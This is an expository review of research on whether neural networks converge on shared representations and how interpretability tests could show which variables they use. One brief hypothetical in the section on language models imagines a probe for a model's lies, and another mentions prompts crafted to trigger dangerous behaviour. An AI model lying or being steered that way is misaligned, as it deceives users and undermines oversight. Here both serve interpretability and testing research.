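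$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} S^A_{ij}S^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (S^A_{ij})^2\,\sum_{ij} (S^B_{ij})^2}}$$

Both measures equal 1 for identical representations, but they can disagree about everything else. Suppose that each network places six pictures along a single line:

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Lorry | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

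The CKA is 0.97. With $k = 2$ the neighbour overlap is 1, because in both networks every animal's two nearest neighbours are the other animals, and likewise for the vehicles. With $k = 1$ the overlap is 0, because every picture has a different nearest neighbour in the two networks. The cat's, for example, is the dog in network A and the horse in network B. Both networks therefore separate animals from vehicles, but they arrange the pictures within each group differently.

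### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different data, objectives and even types of input, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a wide range of new visual tasks were more alike in which images they represented as close together than those that did badly.

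Huh and colleagues got a more surprising result when they compared vision models with language models. They showed the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, and they leave open whether that means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

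They suggest that convergence has several causes. Bigger models can reach good solutions that smaller ones can't, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. Also, the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. We saw a similar effect when we added drivers to the junction, but it pushed the agent towards keeping all 16 states. Having many tasks therefore better explains why models would agree about the world than why they would agree about what to leave out.

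Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world made of separate events. Each sense records every event without losing anything, and the learner has to distinguish pairs of events that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. The best representation gives two events $a$ and $b$ a similarity of

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant. If each event has a probability of 0.1 and the pair has a probability of 0.05, five times what chance would give, this is log₂ 5, or 2.3. Recording events in words instead of pixels only relabels them, and their probabilities stay the same. A vision model and a language model would therefore end up with the same table of similarities.

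Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. The proof also doesn't fix how close together in time two events must be to count as a pair, or which events a learner encounters. Two learners that differ in either respect can end up with different tables of probabilities. The result is therefore closer to the modest reading in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), on which models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise defends the claim that representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

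### How much of the similarity is chance?

Even unrelated representations score above zero on average. One can measure this baseline by shuffling the captions, so that each picture is paired with a random one, and recalculating the score. For neighbour overlap, the average shuffled score is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures. For CKA, it depends on the networks. It is about 0.1 if two layers each spread their activity evenly over 100 dimensions, and about 0.29 if they spread it evenly over 300. Wider networks can therefore score higher even if they have learned nothing in common.

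Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to match well by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both problems by repeating the whole procedure on shuffled pairs, including the search for the best layers. They find the threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$ to

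$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big)$$

If a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35, the large model has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score, 0.08 compared with 0.13.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to which, but not on the overall arrangement or the distances. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

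Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA. The layer with the highest chance score sets the threshold, even if the best real match is in another layer. If that layer's chance score grows quickly with model size, the correction does too. They measured the trend as a rank correlation between score and language model size, where 1 means every larger model scores higher. The correction reduced the trend from 0.89 to −0.02 in the BLOOMZ family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested.

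So it is still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges. The trend in neighbour overlap isn't entirely secure either, because a technical choice that few readers would notice can reverse it. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activity values before comparing networks. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues found a trend of 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it, though this is only one model family at one depth.

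### How fine the agreement is

The six pictures matched at $k = 2$ but not at $k = 1$, and agreement between real networks also depends on how close the neighbours are. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for the neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures in increasingly large collections. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 to 0.008 in one of 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

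When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed stable across collection sizes. The models therefore do agree, but only coarsely. Pairs of models that take the same kind of input had much higher overlaps, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just a quirk of the measure.

They also tested 55 language models to see whether the original trend had continued. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models were no more similar to the vision model than the trend predicted, and usually less. Extrapolating the trend predicted their similarity less accurately than guessing the average. The trend partly continued on two older measures of how well a model predicts text and everyday events.

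Koepke and colleagues coarse-grained the representations directly, using ImageNet pictures with detailed captions. They kept only the strongest modes of each representation, as in the kernel methods of the last section, and calculated the rank correlation between distances in the vision network and distances in the language network. The correlation was 0.75 with three modes and 0.55 with all of them. Networks trained on the same kind of data have similar weaker modes, so those modes aren't noise. For these networks, then, discarding the weaker modes keeps most of what vision and language have in common.

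Fine detail can't be the whole explanation, though. Within a single class, such as pictures of one breed of dog, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models, but across all the pictures it was only 51–58%. Longer captions improved agreement up to about 100–250 words and then stopped helping, so missing description doesn't explain the remaining gap.

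*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relations and distances. To capture relations across a whole representation, the paper joins all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models' trees share. Across 204 pairs of models, this count rose with model size in much the same way as neighbour overlap. But every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the shared ones, so the count mostly repeats neighbour overlap.

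You and colleagues then weighted each shared link by $e^{-|\delta|/t}$, so that links whose lengths differed counted less. Here δ is the difference between the logarithms of a link's two lengths, and $t$ is the tolerance. For neighbours, 86% of the original similarity remained at a tolerance of 1, 39% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01, which they describe as much weaker convergence. All three figures are close to what we would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by about 16% on average. That is a serious mismatch for anyone who needs exact distances, but the agreement may be good enough to tell whether a lorry is more like a bus than a horse.

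### The same information in a different arrangement

Some of these differences don't matter for a theory of abstraction. The uniqueness requirement allows different labels for the same partition, but a similarity measure may count a change of labels as disagreement.

Two linear autoencoders can keep the same information but encode it differently. Each network compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Doubling one of those numbers and halving the weights that multiply it leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but it changes the distances between encoded inputs. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of these networks from different random starting points. Without weight decay, which penalises large weights, none of the 48 pairs at each finite sample size agreed closely on these distances, and more data didn't help. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once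 they had about 4,000 examples. Apart from the effects of limited data, the networks trained without weight decay kept the same information as those trained with it, since one can convert between their codes without loss.

Model stitching is a better test of shared information. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another with a learned linear map, and test whether the combined network still works. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model, which could then caption pictures and answer questions about them. The language model could evidently use the visual information once it was linearly mapped. But the map was trained on examples, so its success doesn't show that the language model already had the same variables.

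### Do dictionaries of features recur?

Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison, because each feature in a dictionary is a candidate variable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same network's activity and changed only the random seed that sets their starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. The same problem appeared in three language models, though it was less severe for some kinds of autoencoder.

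Making a sparse autoencoder's dictionary larger fills in missing information but doesn't lead to a final list of basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features added information that the smaller dictionary had missed, while others did the same job as features it already had. Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the features themselves and found that many split into simpler parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

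These studies show that the tool fails the uniqueness requirement, but they don't show that networks differ. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries all described the same network. If two dictionaries for one network share 30% of their features, a similar figure for two different networks would be no evidence that the networks use different variables. Features that do recur are more informative. For example, Huh and colleagues mention "Rosetta neurons", individual neurons that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. A theory of natural abstractions would have to predict which features recur, not just that some do.

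### The world, the data or the training

Networks might agree because the world has a structure that any good learner will find. They might also agree because they learn from the same human photographs and text, or because people build and train them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility, noting that researchers often want AI to resemble human thinking and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

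One way to separate these explanations is to compare pairs of models that differ in how much they have in common. Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap as they enlarged a set of captioned pictures from 256 to 16,384, keeping the number of neighbours at ten. The changes below are calculated from the median rates they report.

| Pair | Change in overlap |
|---|---|
| Two Pythia language models with different random seeds | −4% |
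| Two vision models | −58% |
| A vision model and a language model | −91% |
| Chance | −98% |

Models that have more in common agree at a finer level. They all model the same world, so the world's structure alone can't explain the differences between the rows, though it could still explain the coarse agreement between vision and language models.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the general point that a representation depends on the input as well as the model. The two Pythia models read identical captions, but a vision model and a language model receive different inputs, so part of the last drop may reflect the difference between a picture and its caption. A useful control would give one language model two captions for each picture, written by different people. If its neighbours changed nearly as much between the two sets of captions as they do between the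 vision model and the language model, the captions would probably explain most of the drop.

Changing the task also changes the representation. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures paired with text, has representations more similar to those of language models than other vision models do. Huh and colleagues found that this similarity fell after CLIP was trained further to classify ImageNet pictures.

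Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show exactly how data and task combine in a small linear network. Its inputs are red or blue squares and circles. They ask whether the network represents shape in the same way for both colours, and measure this by the cosine α of the angle between two directions: from red circle to red square, and from blue circle to blue square. If α is 1, the network has a single direction for shape. At the end of training

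$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

As in the two-bit system, the third variable is whether shape and colour match, with red squares and blue circles counting as matches. The number $\nu_x$ measures how strongly the inputs vary with this variable compared with shape, and $\nu_y$ measures the same for the answers the network has to give.

Suppose $\nu_x = 1$. If the network has to report shape and colour separately, $\nu_y = 0$ and α is 1. If the answers depend equally on shape and on the match, α is 0, and knowing the direction for shape among red objects doesn't help with blue ones. The starting weights don't appear in the formula, so two such networks with the same data and task end up with the same α. Networks that see the same objects but have different tasks can have different values. The result is about a very simple network. Yang and colleagues find that in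 networks with a common type of nonlinear neuron, the inputs matter more and the task less.

### Is it only human-scale data?

Sceptics about natural abstractions can attribute the coarse agreement to human choices in the training data rather than to the structure of reality. People photograph things that interest them, at a human scale and with cameras designed for human eyes, then describe the pictures in words they already have. Two models that learn to separate animals from vehicles may therefore have learned how people sort the world. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and chose what to measure. Physics uses different descriptions at different scales, so models trained on more data might learn several separate sets of variables instead of a single shared one.

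A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that human choices depend partly on the world. People have a word for dogs partly because dogs stay in one piece, breed with other dogs and behave in predictable ways. A photographer chooses whether to photograph a dog, but its legs move with its body whatever the photographer chooses. Human data may therefore carry the world's structure into the models. If so, convergence through shared data is consistent with the hypothesis. This argument is plausible for dogs but less convincing for categories such as "furniture" or "weed", which depend on what people do with things.

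The present evidence can't settle the matter. The comparisons between senses all pair pictures, videos or sounds that people mostly chose to record or share with text that people wrote, or with captions from AI models that learned from human text. When Koepke and colleagues replaced pictures with other media, the agreement was again coarse. More capable language models were slightly more similar to a video model, but no more similar to an audio model. The audio captions were very short, which may explain the difference.

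Better tests would vary one factor at a time. Researchers could train the same design with the same objective on photographs people chose to take and on recordings from sensors that run continuously. They could also keep the data fixed and change the task. Huh and colleagues expect little convergence between models built for narrow purposes, such as predicting protein structures and keeping a car in its lane. It would also be useful to test models that predict the effects of actions, since an agent that can push things learns about them differently from one that only watches. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this area as largely unexplored.

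Suppose one model learns from continuous seismograph recordings and another from newspapers. A large earthquake registers on instruments thousands of kilometres away and also gets wide newspaper coverage, so on Wentworth's account both models should develop variables for its time, location and strength. If the seismograph model predicted its recordings well but grouped them in ways that didn't correspond to earthquakes, shared human data would be the better explanation for the agreement between vision and language models.

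## How can the theory be tested on a trained model?

Finding a pattern in a network's activity that predicts its behaviour does not show that the network uses the variable the theory picked out. The pattern may be a proxy that accompanies the real variable in the cases examined but not in others. The standard example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, so it can misclassify a wolf photographed without any.

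### A standard of proof from physics

The philosopher Freeborn (2026), in *Certifying Learned Variables*, proposes a standard for variables that machine learning finds in physical systems. A variable belongs to the physics if its relationship to the behaviour it supposedly governs survives every change that the relevant theory treats as irrelevant. Freeborn calls the variable certified when there is good reason to believe that the relationship survives these changes. The list of irrelevant changes cannot be based on the variable's own successes, because its defenders could then explain away any failure by saying that the change was relevant after all.

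According to Freeborn, the blocking rule that Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network learned for the Ising model meets this standard for three reasons taken together. First, by universality, the number of dimensions affects large-scale behaviour near the critical point, but the shape of the grid and weak couplings between more distant neighbours do not. Second, Gordon and colleagues' result explains why a search for long-range information should find the right variable. Third, the method gave the correct critical exponent for the Ising model and the correct scaling dimension for the dominoes. These reasons don't depend on anyone recognising the learned rule as majority rule, so researchers could use the same argument to certify a variable that nobody recognised.

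Freeborn contrasts this with softness, a variable for liquids that turn into glass. As such a liquid cools, its particles slow down enormously, although a snapshot of their positions hardly changes. Most particles stay put while small groups suddenly rearrange. Cubuk and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which particles were about to do so from the distances and angles between their neighbours. Softness is the classifier's score, a weighted sum of those measurements. About 90% of particles on the verge of rearranging have positive softness, though this figure alone doesn't reveal how many stable particles do too. In simulations, softness $S$ also fits a formula for how often particles rearrange at temperature $T$:

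$$P(\text{rearrange}\mid S) \propto \exp\big[\Sigma(S) - \Delta E(S)/T\big]$$

Here $\Delta E(S)$ is the energy barrier the particle has to cross, which varies roughly linearly with softness, and $\Sigma(S)$ is an entropy term.

Freeborn thinks nobody can certify softness yet. Although researchers can calculate it, they don't know which physical property it measures, and theories of glass differ on whether local structure governs the slowdown at all. No accepted theory therefore specifies the materials, densities or preparation methods for which the formula should hold, and more data from similar liquids wouldn't identify them. Freeborn also cites a warning from Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, who tested the procedure on a model whose true barrier they knew. With realistic amounts of data, the procedure predicted well but consistently underestimated the barrier.

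Freeborn leaves open whether softness is a proxy or a real variable. It may turn out to be a real variable once a theory specifies in advance which changes should not affect it. For example, such a theory might predict that changing the density alters how many particles are soft but not the formula, and an experiment could then test that prediction.

### What could fix the range for a language model?

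Suppose an analyst finds that a language model's activity along one direction is high for 90% of the model's lies. If that direction is more than a proxy for lying, the activity should also be high when the model tells the same lies in French, in a table or at the end of a long conversation. These changes are sensible, but the analyst chose them based on their own idea of lying, not on a theory of how networks represent lies. In physics, by contrast, universality explains why the shape of a magnet's grid doesn't matter.

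Some changes are irrelevant for mathematical reasons, such as reordering the neurons in a layer. Researchers can also write the process that generates the training data, so they know which differences between inputs don't affect what comes next. Where neither applies, a tester can at least list the changes assumed to be irrelevant before seeing any results, and agree to count every failure on the list. This is weaker than Freeborn's standard because the list may be wrong, but it prevents the tester from changing the list afterwards.

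Freeborn expects the situation with glass to recur wherever machine learning finds simple predictors faster than anyone finds a theory to organise them, and language models seem a likely case. Most of the evidence that comes close to meeting the standard therefore comes from artificial data.

### Worlds whose right variables are known

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the usual design for language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves among hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state and update the probabilities after every symbol. This list of probabilities, called the belief state, contains all the information in the past symbols that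 helps predict future ones. Once the observer has seen enough symbols, the distinct belief states correspond to the causal states of computational mechanics.

One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. Suppose an observer sees the first two symbols without knowing where in the cycle the sequence started. If they are 01, the random bit must be next. If they are 10, the next symbol is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal odds. Both histories give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0, but the chance that the symbol after that is 0 is 100% in the first case and 25% in the second. An observer who merged the two histories would predict the next symbol just as well but the following one much worse. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so the theory doesn't strictly require it to keep the distinction at each step, and only an experiment can show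 whether it does.

Shai and colleagues recorded the network's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and looked for a linear map from these numbers to the correct belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activity. It emerged gradually during training. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

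Their second process emits two random bits and then a third that records whether the first two differ. This is the third variable of the two-bit system, and a network needs it to predict the third bit. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between belief states in the network's activity. The distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements, and the distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%. The network therefore kept distinctions it didn't need to predict the next symbol. The full arrangement of belief states appeared only when they combined the activity of all the layers.

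A network would fail this test if the map did no better than it does with shuffled belief states, or if it recovered only the next-symbol predictions. Passing would show that the network keeps the right distinctions, but a theory of abstraction also requires it to drop the others, and its activity could still contain a lot of useless detail about the past. A stricter test would compare the network's activity for different histories that lead to the same belief state. The process itself generates these histories, and the differences between them are irrelevant changes in Freeborn's sense.

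*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee et al., 2026) applied the test to six openly available language models that had not been trained on such data. Each language model read a sequence of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these hidden Markov models were new, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear maps recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ (the fraction of the variation explained) between 0.83 and 0.99 in the best layer.

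They also tested whether the models use this information, which Shai and colleagues had not done. The predictions became much worse when they overwrote the relevant part of the activity with an unrelated belief state, but stayed about as good when the overwriting preserved the right belief state.

Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict almost optimally, so the results don't show how often models fail to find the belief state. In one of the four families of processes, the belief state and the next-letter predictions are linearly equivalent, so tests on the ten processes in that family can't show which of the two a model represents. Maps fitted for one process also recovered the belief states of related processes better than they should have, which suggests that some of what they recover isn't specific to one process. For most combinations of model and process,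 a separate readout trained on the model's activity predicted the next letter better than the model did, so the models' own predictions were less accurate than their activity allowed.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends the approach by using the geometry of belief states to interpret what the attention mechanism computes. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) takes a useful step towards real language, for which nobody can write down the correct belief states. It hides a variable with eight values in realistic text and tests whether a small transformer trained on the text tracks it.

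These experiments are good evidence that networks keep the information they need to make predictions. They don't show that networks find the same variables regardless of what they have to predict, because the experimenters chose both the symbols and the task.

### Estimating mediation and redundancy

A tester can also check whether a candidate variable Λ is a natural latent. For example, if Λ is the topic of a news article, the tester can split the article in half and measure how much information the halves share beyond the topic (the mediation error) and how uncertain the topic remains given only one half (the redundancy error).

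Wentworth and Lorell calculated the redundancy error for Carol's coins with a short program, because two batches of 1,000 flips have only about a million combinations of head counts. Articles have far too many possibilities for this, so a tester has to train predictors instead. To test redundancy, the tester trains a classifier to guess the topic from one half of an article. Its average error on new articles, measured in bits, can't be below the true uncertainty, so it gives an upper limit on the redundancy error. To test mediation, the tester trains two predictors of the second half, one that gets only the topic and one that also gets the first half. The difference between their average errors estimates what the topic leaves out. This estimate is less safe, because if the predictor that gets both inputs fails to use patterns in the first half, the difference is too small and the topic looks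 like a better mediator than it is.

The candidate should at least have a smaller total error than a constant, which leaves all the shared information unexplained. Suppose the halves share 50 bits and there are 16 equally likely topics, so the topic has 4 bits of entropy. Even if either half alone reveals the topic perfectly, the topic can account for at most 4 of the 50 bits, which leaves a mediation error of at least 46. The topic then has a smaller total error than the constant but is still far from a natural latent. The halves also share names, places and a style, so a theory of text will probably need to use many latent variables at once, as condensation does.

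The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable makes predictions about networks with a bottleneck. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries everything forward in a fixed-length list of numbers. In text that the network generates, the first half can influence the second only through that list, so the list at the halfway point is a perfect mediator. It must therefore determine anything that each half reveals on its own. If each half leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the topic, the list leaves at most 0.1 bits. No experiment can refute the theorem, so a tester who can't find the topic in the list should conclude that the search missed it, perhaps because the list stores it in a scrambled form.

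Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to keep the smallest mediator. This expectation is riskier, and so more interesting to test. A tester could train a series of recurrent networks with shorter and shorter lists, and record which variables each network still represents. The results would count against this expectation if the smaller networks lost a variable with low errors of both kinds but kept details that helped them less with the rest of the text.

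### Disturbing what the theory says to ignore

A tester can also try to break the separation of scales that Greenspan and colleagues want. The tester first chooses a behaviour, a tolerance ε and a maximum size for the alterations. The tester then runs the network on an input, holds the directions the scheme keeps at their original values, and alters the rest within the size limit. After repeating this for many inputs and many alterations, the tester records the largest change in the behaviour. If it exceeds ε, the scheme has failed. The tester should also report how many directions the scheme keeps, since a scheme that keeps all of them passes automatically.

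Random alterations will almost never produce the largest change in behaviour, because their effects mostly cancel. If the behaviour responds linearly to 1,000 discarded directions, the chance that a random disturbance has even half the effect of the most harmful one of the same size is less than one in 10^60. The tester has to search deliberately, for example by repeatedly calculating which small change to the activity moves the behaviour most and applying it. In a linear system, this finds the maximum immediately. In a real network, it may miss something worse, so a search can disprove the claim that the discarded directions are harmless, but proving it would take a mathematical argument.

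An alteration can also be an unfair test if it puts the network in a state that no input would produce. It is more realistic to replace the discarded part of the activity with what the network computed for a different input, though the two parts may still never occur together in practice. If the worry is that somebody could trigger dangerous behaviour with an unusual prompt, it is better to search for two prompts that produce activity that matches in every direction the scheme keeps but lead to different behaviour.

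Greenspan and colleagues list several explanations for a failure. The scheme may follow the wrong scale, put its cutoff in the wrong place, keep less detail than the computation needs, or have discarded a dangerously irrelevant feature. Each explanation suggests a repair, and repairing a theory is normal science. But the failed test can't then count as evidence for the repaired scheme, because it guided the repair. By Freeborn's standard, the repaired scheme needs a new test, with changes that played no part in the repair.

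### Swapping variables between runs

The fourth kind of test asks whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, including its intermediate steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base it on the theory of causal abstraction. Let $\tau$ translate the states of a network $L$ into values of the variables in an algorithm $H$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

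$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. Their network has two neurons for each check. One is active when the first of the two inputs is larger, and the other is active when the second is larger, so neither is active when the inputs match.

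A tester runs the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0. The tester then runs it on 1, 0, 0, 1, where neither pair matches, and copies the activity of the first pair of neurons into the original run. Under the algorithm, two failed checks agree, so the output should now be 1. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Accuracy is the fraction of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Accuracy near chance means the network doesn't carry out the algorithm in the way the tester thought.

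In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. The tester then learns a map to new coordinates, applies it to the activity, swaps some of the coordinates and maps the result back. Most researchers use linear maps, although the definition doesn't require them.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without some such restriction, some map will perfectly align any network with any algorithm. The proof needs only fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activity. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can identify each input, look up what the algorithm would do with it and produce whatever activity gives the required answer. Because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself, a perfect alignment doesn't show that the network does it.

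They showed that this happens in practice. With nonlinear maps, networks with random weights reached over 80% accuracy on a task of judging whether pairs of inputs match. Language models with random weights reached 100% on a task of identifying which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The smallest trained models tested can't do that task at all, but they could also be aligned with an algorithm for it.

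Linear maps avoid this problem but can miss variables that are there. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-random-bits process perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models represent their estimates of a mean and a spread along smooth, curved surfaces, and examines when standard linear methods of changing such estimates have unintended effects. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

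One of their own results suggests a partial answer, because the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. A tester could therefore fix a range of maps in advance, from simple to complicated, and compare the trained network with an untrained copy at each level. If the trained network reaches high accuracy with a much simpler map than the untrained copy needs, training has probably made the variable more accessible. Geiger and colleagues think that which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. This suggests that the tester should also fit the map on some inputs and require it to work on other kinds of input specified beforehand.

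Even with restricted maps, the test may not select a single set of variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a second algorithm that compares all four inputs at once and never checks the last two separately. Combining two of its variables recovers the missing check, so it translates exactly into the first algorithm. Which of the two a tester reports depends on which interventions they treat as basic. Interchange interventions are thus a good way to test whether a network uses a variable that a theory has already chosen, but they can't replace the theory.

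### A proposed experiment: one magnet, two questions

Researchers could directly test the main disagreement about natural abstractions by training identical networks on data from the same magnet to answer different questions. The following design is a proposal.

The theory can be tested on networks trained with samples from a simulated two-dimensional Ising magnet. The magnet is somewhat below its critical temperature, at $K = 0.5$, with as many samples magnetised up as down. Each network takes a 4×4 block of spins as input. Half of the networks learn to report whether most spins in a region 50 sites away point up. The other half learn to report the block's parity, which is whether its number of up-spins is odd. The networks are paired, one for each question, and both networks in a pair start with the same weights and train on the same blocks in the same order.

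Reversing one spin always changes the block's parity but rarely changes the direction most of the block points. Reversing all 16 changes that direction but leaves the parity unchanged. Since up and down are equally likely overall, the parity gives no information about the distant region. Under any theory, the network that predicts the distant region should represent the block's magnetisation, so the informative test is whether the parity network does too.

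| View | Prediction for the parity network |
|---|---|
| Learners converge on what survives at a distance, whatever their task | More magnetisation than in the controls |
| The question decides which variables a learner keeps | Parity, and no more magnetisation than in the controls |
| The strongest patterns in the input decide | More magnetisation than in the controls, because blocks differ mainly in their magnetisation |
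| Natural latents | None, because reporting parity doesn't require linking the block to anything else |

The experiment needs controls because a network can find the parity by counting the up-spins, and that count is the magnetisation in different units. One control is to train parity networks on independent random spins and test them on blocks from the magnet. With random spins, a network can find the parity just as well by counting the spins that match any fixed pattern of ups and downs, so the data don't favour the magnetisation. A second control is an untrained network. The magnetisation is a sum of the inputs, so a linear map could probably recover it even from the activations of a network with random weights. The experiment should therefore measure how much of the variation in the last hidden layer follows the magnetisation, and whether swapping that part between runs changes the network's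 answer.

The first and third views make the same prediction, and adding a second block of spins shows why this design can't separate them. Each network would also receive a block from an unrelated magnet, and the parity network would be asked about all 32 spins. Only the first block contains information about the distant region, but the two blocks are interchangeable in the parity network's task, so on average it will represent both magnetisations equally well. Its training includes no data from far away, so if it keeps the magnetisation, the reason must be patterns within the blocks. Wentworth could answer that these patterns and the information at a distance have the same cause, which is that neighbouring spins tend to agree. That is true of this magnet, but it needn't be true of every system.

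He could also object that the hypothesis isn't about networks with one narrow task. Researchers could then add questions one at a time, such as the energy of the block or the value of a spin just outside it, and record when the networks begin to share the magnetisation. Sharing it after a few questions that don't depend on the direction of the spins would be good evidence for convergence, but if the networks share it only once a question requires it, the questions explain the agreement.

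Universality provides the range Freeborn asks for, at least near the critical point. A linear map that finds the magnetisation in networks trained on a square grid should still work, without refitting, on samples from magnets with weak diagonal couplings. The tester would have to choose the coupling strengths and temperatures before looking at the results.

Parity is hard to learn, and a network that hasn't learned it can't be used to test the theory. A network can also score well without learning parity by always answering "even", because many blocks have all their spins aligned at this temperature. Researchers should therefore train on equal numbers of odd and even blocks, which still leaves the parity uninformative about the distant region.

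Shai and colleagues' process with two random bits resembles the parity half of the design. A later symbol depended on whether the bits differed, so their network kept track of that, and a network that learns the parity of a block may well represent it internally too. But their networks all had the same task, predicting the next symbol, while the proposal is meant to change the task and keep the world the same.
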